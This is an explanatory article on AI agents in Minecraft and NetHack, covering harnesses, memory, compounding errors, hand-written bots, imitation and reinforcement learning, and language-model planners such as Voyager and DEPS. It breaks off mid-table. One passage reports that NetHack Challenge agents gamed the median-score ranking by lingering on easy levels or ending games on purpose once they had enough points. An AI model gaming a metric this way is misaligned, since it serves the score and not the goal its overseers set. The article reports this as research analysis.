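# AI agents in Minecraft, NetHack and other open-ended game worlds

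## The two games and how an AI agent plays them

Minecraft and NetHack are computer games in which a player starts with almost nothing and works towards a goal thousands of actions away. Minecraft, which the Swedish company Mojang released in full in 2011, is the best-selling video game of all time. NetHack is a free game from 1987 that a group of volunteers still maintains, and it is known for being very hard to win even once. Both interest AI researchers because they generate a new world for every game, so a memorised list of moves is useless and the player has to look around and work out what to do.

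A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it reads the state of the game, chooses an action and reads the result. Agents of this kind finished both Minecraft and NetHack in September and October 2026, while published benchmark scores for NetHack were still below 10 out of 100. These results are easier to reconcile once you know what the games demand of a player and how much of each game an agent gets to see.

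### Minecraft

The world of Minecraft is made of cubic blocks of wood, dirt, stone, ore, water and lava. A player breaks blocks, carries them, and places them elsewhere or combines them into tools. The game generates the terrain from a number called the seed, and a new seed gives a new world with its own caves and villages. Players don't have to pursue any goal, and many spend years building castles. The conventional ending is to kill a boss monster called the Ender Dragon, and people usually mean this when they talk about an agent "beating" Minecraft.

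To get diamonds, a player starts by collecting wood from a tree with bare hands. The wood is used to make planks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which a wooden one only destroys. A furnace turns the ore into iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Players call this sequence of tools and materials, each needed to get the next, the technology tree.

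The player next needs obsidian, a black rock that forms where water meets lava and that only a diamond pickaxe can mine. Players with a bucket often skip the diamonds and let the obsidian form in place. A rectangular obsidian frame, once lit, becomes a portal to the Nether, an underworld made largely of lava. A fortress there holds fiery monsters called blazes, which drop rods that the player grinds to powder. The player combines the powder with an ender pearl to make an Eye of Ender. The pearls come from Endermen, tall creatures that teleport towards anyone who looks at them. When thrown, an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure that holds a portal with room for twelve eyes. This portal leads to the End, where the dragon circles above an island and crystals on tall pillars keep restoring its health.

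*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) divides this route into thirteen steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. The steps vary widely in length. Making a crafting table takes seconds, while finding a fortress may take hours. Throughout, the player also has to eat and survive nights full of monsters.

In Minecraft's ordinary survival mode, a player who dies reappears at a bed or at the starting point. The items they were carrying stay where they died for five minutes, then vanish. Buildings, chests and portals remain in place.

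### NetHack

NetHack's screen is made up of text characters. An "@" is usually the hero, a "d" might be a dog or a jackal, and dots are floor. Nothing moves until the player does, so the player can take any amount of time to choose a move.

The hero has to go down through a dungeon of more than 50 levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom and carry it back up. After that come five final levels, the four Elemental Planes and the Astral Plane, and on the last of these the hero must offer the Amulet on the altar of the right god. Players call this ascension, and it is the only way to win. The dungeon also has side branches, such as the Gnomish Mines, so the hero rarely goes straight down. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) presents the software that most AI research on the game uses. It estimates that expert wins take tens of thousands of turns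 and average wins take hundreds of thousands. That is ten to a hundred times the length of a game of StarCraft or Dota 2.

Much of the important information in NetHack is hidden. A level appears on the screen only as the hero sees it, and monsters keep moving in the parts the hero has left. Some doors and passages stay invisible until the hero searches next to them, often many times in a row. A newly found potion is labeled only by a description such as "pink". The game reshuffles these labels at every start, so knowing how to identify potions safely is much more useful than remembering that pink meant healing last time. An object may also carry a curse that the hero discovers only after putting it on.

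Küttler and colleagues illustrate NetHack with an example from a YouTube guide. The hero must cross water to get past Medusa. Water rusts armour and wipes scrolls blank, and a kraken in it may seize and drown the hero. Greasing the armour stops the kraken from gripping it, but a cursed can of grease coats the hero's hands and makes them drop their weapon. The hero can also freeze the water with magic. Medusa's gaze then kills the hero unless they cover their eyes with a towel or reflect the gaze with a mirror. A player who reaches the shore without either made the mistake of walking past one long before, perhaps twenty levels up.

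NetHack has permadeath, which means that when a character dies, the player has to start over with a new one in a new dungeon. Players can save a game to take a break, but NetHack deletes the save afterwards, and Küttler and colleagues forbid agents under evaluation from reloading to get around permadeath. They consider the game solved only when an agent ascends ten times in a row, on unseen seeds and with a random character each time, which is much harder than ascending once. The longest human streak they found on that version of the game was 61 ascensions, though not necessarily with random characters.

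### One turn of an agent

The harness is the software between the model and the game that supplies observations, actions, memory and tools. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that averages scores over six games, uses a simple harness. The example of a hungry hero in NetHack shows how it works.

Before the first move, the harness sends the model the aim of the game, a list of commands with short descriptions, and some tips. Each turn starts with an *observation* in text. A converter turns the screen into sentences about what lies in which direction, and the harness adds a map made of characters, the inventory and the hero's condition, which now includes "Hungry". The model then does its *reasoning*, which may run to pages or be absent, depending on the model and the set-up. It writes an *action*, here the word "eat", and the harness passes the matching key press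 to the game. The *result* is a question about what to eat, with the letters of the edible items in the pack. On the next turn, the right action is one of those letters. If the model writes an invalid command, the harness reports the error and carries out a default action, such as waiting or a step north, so that the game continues.

The harness also determines the agent's *memory*, because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the harness gives it again. The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. NetHack's map is a grid of 21 by 79 characters, so including the map from every turn of a 50,000-turn game would take about 83 million characters, and the harness has to leave some of that out.

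The crudest solution is to keep the last few turns and drop the rest. Paglieri and colleagues keep 16 observations. The older ones include only the game's messages and the description of the surroundings, while the current one also includes the inventory and the hero's condition. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) keeps five turns of interaction and shows the two latest observations. Dropping older turns does fairly little harm in NetHack, because the screen keeps showing the parts of the current level that the hero has seen. But the agent loses anything from those turns that the screen doesn't show, such as the layout of other levels or the reason it came back upstairs.

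A better solution, and the usual one in long runs, is compaction, which replaces a history that has grown too long with a shorter summary. The agent continues from the summary and loses anything left out of it, unless it has stored that information elsewhere. In the Minecraft run that Faldor and colleagues describe, each agent could therefore write notes to files, some private and some open to its teammates. It was instructed to record there whatever had to survive a compaction, such as unfinished work and next steps.

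The way a harness carries information forward can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results in a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with a harness that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing. It scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and used compaction for long conversations. Because two things changed at once, the improvement can't be attributed to compaction alone. But the model was the same in both cases, and judging it by the first score alone would have badly underrated it.

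### Three ways of acting

Harnesses also differ in what the agent sees and what counts as one action. There are three main arrangements, and some systems mix them.

An agent can play as people do, from the *screen, with keyboard and mouse*. It sees only what a human player sees, so it isn't told the name of the block in front of it or the distance to the lava, and it has to aim. It also has to act quickly, because Minecraft, unlike NetHack, keeps running between the player's moves. One solution is to pause the game while the agent decides what to do. This was done when GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a first-person puzzle game, and about two hours of play took almost 24 hours, according to the technology site tbreak. Along with the screenshots, the model received the player's coordinates, which aren't normally on a human player's screen. Faldor and colleagues, whose own agents played Minecraft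 through programs, say that playing it from pixels remains much harder. Images used to be a handicap even when speed didn't matter. Several of the models that Paglieri and colleagues tested in 2024 did worse with text and an image than with text alone. Those models are now old, and the Portal run suggests that the handicap has shrunk.

The second arrangement is *text with primitive actions*. A primitive action is the smallest one the game accepts, such as one step or key press. This arrangement suits NetHack, whose screen is already made of characters. The text gives the agent roughly what a human player sees, in a form that is easy to read exactly, without revealing what the game hides.

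The drawback is that the agent has to make many decisions. Küttler and colleagues count 93 actions, of which 16 are movements and 77 are commands like kicking, praying or reading, and many of these commands do nothing on their own. Cupiał and colleagues point out that throwing or zapping something takes the command, then a letter for the object and often a direction as well. The agent can have the right idea and still press the wrong keys. If its history covers only five turns, throwing one dagger also displaces more than half of that history.

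With *programs or skills*, one decision sets off many primitive actions. A skill is a reusable program for a recurring job. Cupiał and colleagues wrote 78 of them for NetHack, with names like explore, goto_room and fight_melee, in a library called CodeHack. The model names a skill, and a Python procedure issues the moves. After each move, the software updates its record of the map and the inventory and checks whether the hero has lost health or a hostile monster has come within reach. If either has happened, the procedure stops and the model chooses again. Otherwise it runs until the job is finished or it can't get any further. If it made no moves at all, the model can receive a short message about that.

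In Minecraft, the agents of Faldor and colleagues had no ready-made skills and wrote their own JavaScript programs using an open-source library called Mineflayer. A typical program might walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The agent then received text giving the player's position, health and inventory, or an error message, and wrote the next program. Half of the programs ran for more than 33.5 seconds, long enough to replace many key presses. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time, and stood idle while the agent read and thought and the game continued.

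This third arrangement changes what the agent knows as well as what it can do. A Mineflayer program can read exactly which blocks are nearby, including those behind solid rock, and even the internal state of the dragon. It can look up the location of diamond ore within a certain radius, while a human player has to dig tunnels to search for it. A route-finding add-on handles walking around obstacles. These tools remove much of what makes exploration hard for people before the agent has made any decision.

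Programs can also leave the agent without information it needs, a problem that is easier to overlook. The agent gets back the text its program printed, so if the program didn't print the nearby monsters, the agent may not know about them until they kill it. A fixed library also limits the agent to jobs it has skills for. CodeHack has routines for dropping cursed items and spare armour but none for dropping gold, so an agent restricted to skills can't drop its gold. Cupiał and colleagues therefore also tested agents that could use both skills and primitive actions.

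### How errors compound

Suppose that a task consists of 13 steps, each of which depends on the one before, as on the road to the Ender Dragon. Suppose also that an agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time, which sounds good. If it has one try at each step, the chance that all thirteen succeed is

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51,

or about the toss of a coin. Now give the agent up to three tries at each step. It fails a step only if all three tries fail, which happens with probability 0.05³, or once in 8,000. The chance of finishing becomes

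(1 − 0.05³)¹³ ≈ 0.998.

Being able to retry steps raises the agent's chance of success from 51% to 99.8% without making it more skilful. To do as well with only one try per step, it would have to fail once in 8,000 tries instead of once in 20.

Respawning in Minecraft is close to having several tries. The team of agents that Faldor and colleagues describe died 605 times and still killed the dragon. For an agent that can respawn, the game mostly tests whether it notices what went wrong, gathers its things and goes back with a better idea. Under permadeath, avoiding fatal errors matters most. A NetHack player with only a one in 10,000 risk of dying on any given turn has about a 14% chance of surviving 20,000 turns. Winning requires caution and preparation for dangers that are still many levels away.

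This calculation is a simplification that assumes the tries are independent and a failed try causes no lasting loss. An agent that misunderstands why it fell into the lava may well do the same thing three times. If every failure were of that kind, the extra tries would add nothing and the answer would stay at 51%. In Minecraft, a failed try often does cause lasting loss, because the dead player's equipment disappears after five minutes and the next try then starts from further back. The one-try case is too strict for NetHack, where only fatal errors rule out a second try. A hero who misses a hidden door can search again, and many fights go badly without ending in death.

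### Exploration, memory and recovery

Keeping to a plan over thousands of actions takes several abilities, and distinguishing three of them makes the evidence on these agents easier to understand.

*Exploration* is finding the places, objects and rules that the agent needs for its goal but doesn't yet know, without spending too long on what it already knows. Examples include searching a dead end for a hidden door and finding out what a pink potion does.

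*Memory* means keeping information after it has left the current observation and using it when it becomes relevant. It covers facts, such as where a chest is, and intentions, such as why the agent was saving a wand.

*Recovery from errors* means noticing that something has gone wrong and getting back to a position from which the agent can still reach the goal. A Minecraft agent can respawn after dying, so it gets many chances to recover, while a NetHack agent has to recover before its hero dies.

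In practice, these three abilities are hard to separate. Cupiał and colleagues use a series of small test levels in which the agent must find a staircase among three, five or ten rooms joined by corridors, with some of the doors hidden. They write that the five-room level puts more pressure on keeping a direction, remembering which parts the agent has already explored, and returning from short detours without getting stuck in a loop. Those are roughly the same three abilities, in a level with hardly any danger. If an agent walks into the same empty room for the fourth time, it may not know how to search a level, it may have forgotten the room, or it may know that something is wrong but be unable to think of anything else to try. The final score is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires examining the agent's moves or using a test that isolates one ability.

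## Hand-written bots and players trained inside the games

People were building automatic players for these games long before language models could play them, and some researchers still build players that don't use a language model as the planner. One way is to write a bot, an ordinary program with rules for each situation, which researchers call a *symbolic* player. The other is to train a neural network. Imitation learning adjusts the network until it predicts what a recorded player did next. In reinforcement learning, the network plays the game, gets a number called a reward when certain things happen, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did before the reward.

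Reinforcement learning has a problem in games as long as these. If the only reward is for winning, an untrained agent that presses keys more or less at random will never receive it, and so has nothing to learn from. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*, and much of the work on NetHack and Minecraft has gone into getting around this problem.

### The first bots to win NetHack

Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, count only two ascensions by bots up to 2020, both in an older version of the game. (They work at Antithesis, a software-testing company that has since built its own search system for winning NetHack.)

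BotHack (2014) was the first bot to win NetHack. *LuckyMera* (2023), a paper on a framework for building NetHack agents, praises BotHack for recognising what kind of level it was on and for finding its way with A*, a standard method for computing short paths. But the paper attributes the win mostly to an exploit that no longer works in the current game.

The other winner, SWAGGINZZZ, ascended in 2019 with a Tourist, one of the weaker starting characters, by predicting the game's random numbers. The game computes these numbers by a fixed rule, so a program that works out the generator's current state can calculate the numbers that follow. SWAGGINZZZ could also influence the next number without using a turn, which let it arrange favourable results. A patch soon removed this trick.

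Both wins depended on flaws in old versions, so they are weak evidence about whether a program could win NetHack by playing well. As of early 2022, no bot was known to have won the then-latest version.

### The NetHack Challenge

The NetHack Learning Environment, released in 2020, connects the real game to the standard interface used by reinforcement-learning software. It also provides more information than a person gets from the screen, where the same character can stand for different things.

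A competition held the next year used this software. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports 631 submissions over 144 days. Teams could enter a symbolic bot, a neural network or a mixture. Agents could use 113 actions, nearly the whole keyboard, and had to play whichever character the game assigned, so playing a strong fighter well wasn't enough. In the final phase, the organisers ran each submission for 4,096 games.

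The agents were ranked by number of ascensions, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. No agent ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. NetHack gives points for many things besides progress towards the Amulet, but the scores still indicate how far the agents were from winning. In a sample of 20,000 human ascensions, the average score was 6.98 million. The winning bot, AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300, which Hambro and colleagues consider only just above a beginner's score.

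Symbolic bots took the top three places. AutoAscend's median score was nearly three times that of RAPH, which won the neural track. RAPH used a neural network for fighting and hand-written rules for eating, exploring and managing its inventory. *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, by Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, reports a gap of more than four times between symbolic and neural agents, presumably because it excludes RAPH.

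AutoAscend's design helps explain the gap. It keeps a record of every level it has visited and the monsters, traps and items it knows about. It uses this record to run routines called strategies, and a more urgent strategy can interrupt a less urgent one. For example, combat interrupts exploring when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat. In a fight, the bot scores each of 34 possible moves and picks the one with the highest score. It eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full, turns to rations when it is hungry, and prays when it is about to faint, but never within 500 turns of the last prayer.

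A neural network would have to learn all this from changes in its score, including the connection between a death by starvation and a corpse it walked past long before. Learning such connections is hard even in much shorter games. Hambro and colleagues add that there was no clear way to give such a network what people already know, such as the monster tables on the NetHack wiki. Programmers could write that knowledge into a symbolic bot's code.

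The scoring also affected how the agents played. Because the ranking used the median score, a team gained most by improving its weakest characters. Some agents stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous, and tended to run out of food there. Others ended the game on purpose once they had enough points. These tactics made sense for winning the prize but didn't help an agent reach the Amulet, so the ranking is only a rough guide to which agent was closest to winning the game. AutoAscend could do much better than its median with an easy character. About one in 20 of its Valkyries scored over 30,000, and about as many reached dungeon level 10.

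### Why the neural networks lost

In 2023, Piterbarg and colleagues tested three explanations for why neural agents played worse than AutoAscend. The agents might lack AutoAscend's division of play into strategies, their networks might be too small to interpret the screen, or the agents might need practice in the game to learn to correct their own mistakes.

To separate these, Piterbarg and colleagues modified AutoAscend to record which of its eleven strategies chose each key press. It played about 110,000 games, or more than 3 billion steps, and they trained networks to imitate it. Some networks also learned to predict the strategy before choosing the key. The simplest networks were LSTMs, an older design that carries a running summary of the game so far. Others added a transformer, the design behind language models. Each network trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor and then played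 new games.

| Player | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, imitation only | 658 | 403 |
| LSTM with strategy labels, imitation only | 931 | 614 |
| LSTM and transformer, imitation only | 1,318 | 914 |
| LSTM and transformer with strategy labels, imitation only | 1,151 | 731 |
| LSTM with strategy labels, imitation and reinforcement learning | 1,551 | 972 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 4,918 |

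All three explanations were partly right. The strategy labels raised the simplest network's mean score by about 40%, while enlarging the same part of the network without the labels had no effect. Adding the transformer helped more, though the labels then hurt slightly. Practice in the game helped the LSTMs most. But the best combination closed only about a ninth of the gap in mean score between the simplest imitator and AutoAscend.

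Roughly doubling the transformer model to 99 million parameters lowered its score, and training on more games stopped helping at a mean score of around 1,000. These networks were small and trained only briefly, so the finding that scale isn't enough can't be extended to models thousands of times larger.

Even after being trained on 100,000 games by a mediocre player, the network plays strikingly worse than that player. One possible reason is that AutoAscend chooses its keys partly from its stored records, which the imitator isn't given and would have to reconstruct from earlier screens. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest a better long-term memory as one thing to try next.

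### Learning Minecraft from videos

There are a vast number of videos of people playing Minecraft, many more than of NetHack. But the videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so an agent can't directly imitate the players' actions.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) solved this by paying people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to work out the player's action at each moment of a video. This is easier than playing, because the network can look at what happens next. If a tree trunk breaks a moment later, the player was holding down the attack button. The network identified key presses with about 91% accuracy. They then used this network to label 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second network to imitate the labelled play using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

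The resulting player chopped trees, swam, hunted animals and raided village chests, but unreliably. In an hour it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, while the paid players made 5.44. After further training to imitate people building a house in their first ten minutes, it was much more reliable at the basics and got as far as making stone tools.

Baker and colleagues then improved the agent with reinforcement learning. They started from a version trained further on videos of the early game, had it play about 1.3 million ten-minute games, and rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, compared with 57% for people given the same goal. It found diamonds in almost 20% of games, compared with 15% for people, but made the diamond pickaxe in only 2.5%, compared with 12%.

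During reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues penalised the agent for moving too far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. Without the penalty, it got better at collecting logs and making planks, but then stalled, probably because it had forgotten how to do the later steps before it reached a point where they would earn a reward.

### Practising in an imagined game

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the first system to find diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings. It uses a *world model*, a network that learns from experience to predict what will follow from an action, including any reward. A second network chooses actions, and a third estimates how much reward a situation will eventually lead to. The agent gathers experience by playing the real game and improves by practising on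 sequences that the world model generates. Each sequence covers only 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds of play, so the agent relies on the third network to estimate the reward that would come later.

DreamerV3 simulates possible futures only during training. When it plays the real game, it takes each action straight from the network that chooses actions, without comparing possible futures first, although people often describe the method as planning.

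In Minecraft, the agent saw a small image and its inventory, and received one point for each of 12 milestones leading to a diamond, as Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* explains. After 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, all ten training runs had found a diamond at least once, which is far easier than finding one in a given game. None of the other algorithms in the comparison got past the iron pickaxe. Each run used one graphics processor for nine days.

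Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the agent may not practise in the real game. It learned a world model from the 2,541 hours of recordings that the VPT project had collected from its paid players, then practised inside that model. When tested in 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft, it made a stone pickaxe in 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, further trained to imitate the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and never found a diamond.

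Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in about 290 of the 1,000 games but got a diamond in only seven of those, even though the pickaxe came after 13 minutes on average and the agent usually had three-quarters of an hour left. Up to the pickaxe, the agent mostly collects common materials and follows recipes, but to get a diamond it has to search underground for something rare. Its world model covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so it may well be unable to tell which tunnels it has already dug. The VPT agent got a diamond in about a quarter of the games in which it made an iron pickaxe, and its games were much shorter, but it had practised in the real game for some 194,000 hours.

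During the test, the researchers' software also gave Dreamer 4 a fixed list of 25 subtasks, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds, so the agent didn't have to remember what to do next. To measure how much the subtasks helped, the researchers also trained and tested a version without them. Before its imagined practice, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games with subtasks and 0.1% without them.

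### Playing Minecraft without having trained on it

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tests whether practice in some games carries over to others. Its agent does contain a language model. The team trained Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, to read an instruction, look at the screen and write keyboard and mouse commands. The training data came mainly from people playing seven commercial games, such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, and three research environments. The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning in those same worlds. The agent got no coordinates or other hidden information, and Minecraft wasn't among the training games.

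The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft on 50 kinds of task involving fighting, gathering and toolmaking, each from 15 different starting configurations. The agent's training as a player had not included the game's look, menus or mechanics. The team says the agent can carry out non-trivial tasks in worlds it hasn't trained in, which would show that its skills transfer. But each Minecraft task is a single instruction, much simpler than reaching the Ender Dragon. On the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 came close to human performance overall but was weaker at combat and gathering, which many of the Minecraft tasks require.

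The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly because there is so much material about the game for Gemini to have learned from. The model could have learned what a pickaxe is for without ever having played, and the test measures whether it can use that knowledge in the game.

### Bringing the reward within reach

Baker and colleagues give a calculation that shows how quickly random exploration becomes hopeless. To get one log from a tree directly in front of it, an agent with ordinary controls must attack for 60 steps in a row. If it attacks or doesn't attack with equal probability at each step, its chance of success is

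(1/2)⁶⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000,000.

The agent that started without imitation never learned to collect logs reliably, even though the log is only the first item and each one would have earned it a reward.

DreamerV3 learned from scratch, without human recordings, but with easier controls. It could craft an item with a single action, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game. Hafner and colleagues made blocks break faster because an agent that chooses partly at random can't be expected to learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps. People had also worked out the 12 milestones, a large part of what a beginner in Minecraft has to find out, and arranged for the agent to receive a point for each.

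NetHack has no equally convenient list of steps to reward. Its score is a poor substitute, as the agents that starved on the upper levels showed. Researchers have since tried a method called Motif, which bases rewards on a language model's preferences. The Minecraft results are good evidence that an agent can learn a long chain of actions once someone has divided it into rewarded steps, but much weaker evidence that it could find the steps by itself or keep to a plan that wasn't built into its training.

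This makes it hard to draw conclusions about general-purpose agents in either direction. A language model has usually read how to make a pickaxe, so it may succeed where random exploration failed. It may still fail at tasks a specialist can do, because it typically has only the one world it is given, while the VPT agent had over a million games to learn from its mistakes. None of the diamond hunters had to decide what to do after finding diamonds. When DreamerV3's results appeared in April 2025, Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind VPT, told Scientific American that killing the Ender Dragon would be an even bigger target.

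## Voyager and later planning agents in Minecraft

From 2023, several groups built Minecraft agents that use what a language model learned about the game in training. They left the model unchanged and changed the software around it, or harness, which controls how the agent picks its next task, what it learns after a failure and what it saves for later. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that sets its own tasks, writes a program for each one and saves the programs that work.

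### One task through Voyager's loop

Voyager is prompted to make as many different discoveries as possible and has no final goal such as killing the Ender Dragon. For each task, OpenAI's GPT-4 writes a program that runs in the game, then revises it up to three times based on the results.

Suppose the character is carrying a stone pickaxe, a furnace, a crafting table, some oak planks, some coal and four pieces of raw iron.

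The *automatic curriculum* is a call to GPT-4 that proposes the next task. The prompt lists the inventory, the blocks and creatures nearby, the character's health, hunger and position, and the tasks that have succeeded and failed so far. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds background by generating and answering questions about the game. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to propose something new but not too hard, and to avoid building and planting because success would be hard to confirm without images, which Voyager doesn't receive. Here, GPT-4 proposes crafting an iron pickaxe.

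Voyager then searches its *skill library*, which holds programs that have worked before. GPT-3.5 writes a short suggestion for how to do the task, and another model converts the suggestion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each stored program has an embedding of its description, and Voyager retrieves the five programs whose embeddings are closest to the suggestion's, which might include one for crafting a stone pickaxe. GPT-4 can copy from these programs or call them inside the new one.

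GPT-4's first program tries to craft an iron pickaxe at the crafting table right away. The recipe takes three iron ingots and two sticks, but the character has only raw iron, so the crafting fails and a message in the game's chat lists the missing ingots. The second program adds a smelting step but uses cobblestone as fuel, which doesn't burn. GPT-4 tended to make this mistake in the real experiments. The third program uses coal, turns planks into sticks and makes the pickaxe.

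Besides these chat messages, GPT-4 receives errors from the software that runs the program. In one case it tried to craft an "acacia axe", got an error because no such item exists, and made a wooden axe instead.

After each attempt, a separate call to GPT-4 compares the task with the character's state, a step Wang and colleagues call *self-verification*. In the example, GPT-4 reports failure twice, each time with advice for the next attempt, then reports success when the pickaxe is in the inventory. GPT-3.5 writes a description of the finished program, and Voyager stores the two together. If the curriculum later proposes a diamond pickaxe, the search will probably retrieve this program. In a test of 309 searches, the five programs retrieved included the right one 96.5% of the time.

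If four attempts fail, Voyager adds the task to the list of failures and gets another from the curriculum. It can return to the failed task later, perhaps with better tools.

### What Mineflayer did for it

Voyager wrote its own skills, unlike CodeHack, whose NetHack skills came from researchers, but it built them on a good deal of existing code. Mineflayer found routes and handled movement and aiming. Wang and colleagues added functions for exploring in one direction until the agent finds something, mining a given block, smelting, and killing a given animal or monster. The mining function finds the nearest blocks of the right kind within 32 blocks, moves the agent to them and digs them out. The prompt to GPT-4 included "Do not cheat" and an instruction to keep to that radius.

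Dying set Voyager back very little, because its character respawned near the closest ground with its whole inventory, which is more lenient than ordinary survival mode. Voyager's results therefore measure how well GPT-4 can choose tasks and write programs for them, and are only weak evidence of whether it could fight or survive using a human player's controls.

### Voyager against other agents

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general designs for language-model agents, which they adapted to Minecraft. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones and works through them. Each agent had three trials of 160 rounds, and wrote and ran one program per round.

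Voyager found 63 different items on average, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT. ReAct and Reflexion never found more than five in a trial. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents, which often stayed in one area. The table gives the average number of rounds each agent needed to reach each level of the technology tree, with the number of successful trials in brackets.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
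|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | never |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | never |
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

Voyager made a wooden tool 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT, a stone tool 8.5 times as fast and an iron tool 6.4 times as fast. These multiples are very rough, because there were only three trials and AutoGPT's times varied enormously. The published list of items from one AutoGPT trial also contains no tools, which is hard to reconcile with three successes out of three. It is still safe to conclude that Voyager was much faster. The single diamond tool is weaker evidence than these multiples.

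### Taking Voyager apart

In an ablation study, Wang and colleagues measured what six parts of Voyager contributed by removing or replacing them one at a time and counting the items the agent found.

Replacing Voyager's automatic curriculum with a random choice of target item cut the number of distinct items the agent obtained by 93%. This is not very surprising, because an agent that has no materials has little chance of making something like iron leggings. A handwritten curriculum also did worse than the automatic one, but it had only ten tasks, leading to a diamond, so it was unlikely to produce a wide range of items. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 orders tasks better than an expert.

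Removing self-verification cut the number of items Voyager discovered by 73%, more than removing either the chat messages or the program errors. An agent that can't tell whether it has finished a task will abandon it too early or repeat it after completing it. Self-verification still made mistakes, and in one case it did not count string in the inventory as evidence that the character had beaten a spider.

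Voyager found less than a fifth as many items when GPT-3.5 wrote its programs as when GPT-4 did. Much of its success therefore depended on the model. Without the skill library, Voyager started just as well but levelled off later, when tasks needed longer programs.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the library was useful in a new world. They emptied the inventory, generated a new map and set four tasks that the agent hadn't done before. These were making a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and filling a bucket with lava. GPT-4 now split each task into subgoals. Voyager had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 rounds, and succeeded in all twelve attempts. It took 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task.

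Without its library, Voyager still succeeded in eleven of the twelve attempts but took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed every time on its own and succeeded four times when it could use Voyager's library. The stored programs therefore saved work, but the loop of feedback and checking made the larger difference. AutoGPT treated a subgoal as finished whenever its program ran without an error, even if the character did not have the item.

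### Explaining a failure before replanning

A few months before Voyager, *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent called DEPS. Its language model writes only the plan, a list of subgoals. A *controller*, here a neural network trained on recorded play, carries out each subgoal. It takes the screen image as input and outputs mouse and keyboard actions.

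When a subgoal fails, DEPS turns the game's information about the character into a short description. The model explains what was wrong with the plan, for example that the ore needed a stone pickaxe, then writes a new one. DEPS also has a selector, a small network that estimates how many steps each possible subgoal would take from the character's position. If the plan calls for wood and the character is in a savanna, the selector chooses nearby acacia trees over oaks in a distant forest.

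Wang, Cai and colleagues tested DEPS and five earlier planning methods on 71 tasks, with 30 runs of each. All the methods used the same controller, so the differences in success came from planning. DEPS succeeded 48.6% of the time on average, compared with 25.8% for the best of the others. Without its selector, DEPS succeeded 39.4% of the time.

Most of these agents depended on being able to replan. When DEPS had to keep its first plan, it completed 28.6% of the basic tasks, such as making a wooden door. When it could replan as many times as the model's context window allowed, about seven or eight, it completed 79.8%. On tasks that required iron, the rate rose from 0.6% to 12.6%. DEPS got a diamond in 0.59% of its ten-minute games with replanning and in none without it.

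### Adding written knowledge

In *Ghost in the Minecraft*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave their agent the game's recipes and pages from a Minecraft wiki. To plan how to get an item, a language model looks up what the item requires, then what each of those things requires, and so on until it reaches things the character can pick up directly. A second step turns each subgoal into a short list of actions such as "explore", "approach" and "dig down". The agent saves the lists that work, and after several successes with the same goal, the model condenses them into a general plan for next time.

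The agent obtained all 262 items in its test at least once. The test included items from the ordinary surface world and its caves, but not those available only from villagers, treasure chests or special structures. Zhu and colleagues measured what each part of the agent contributed by adding the parts one at a time and running 40 ten-minute games with each version.

| Version | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
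|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0% | 0% |
| + splitting the goal into subgoals | 2.5% | 0% |
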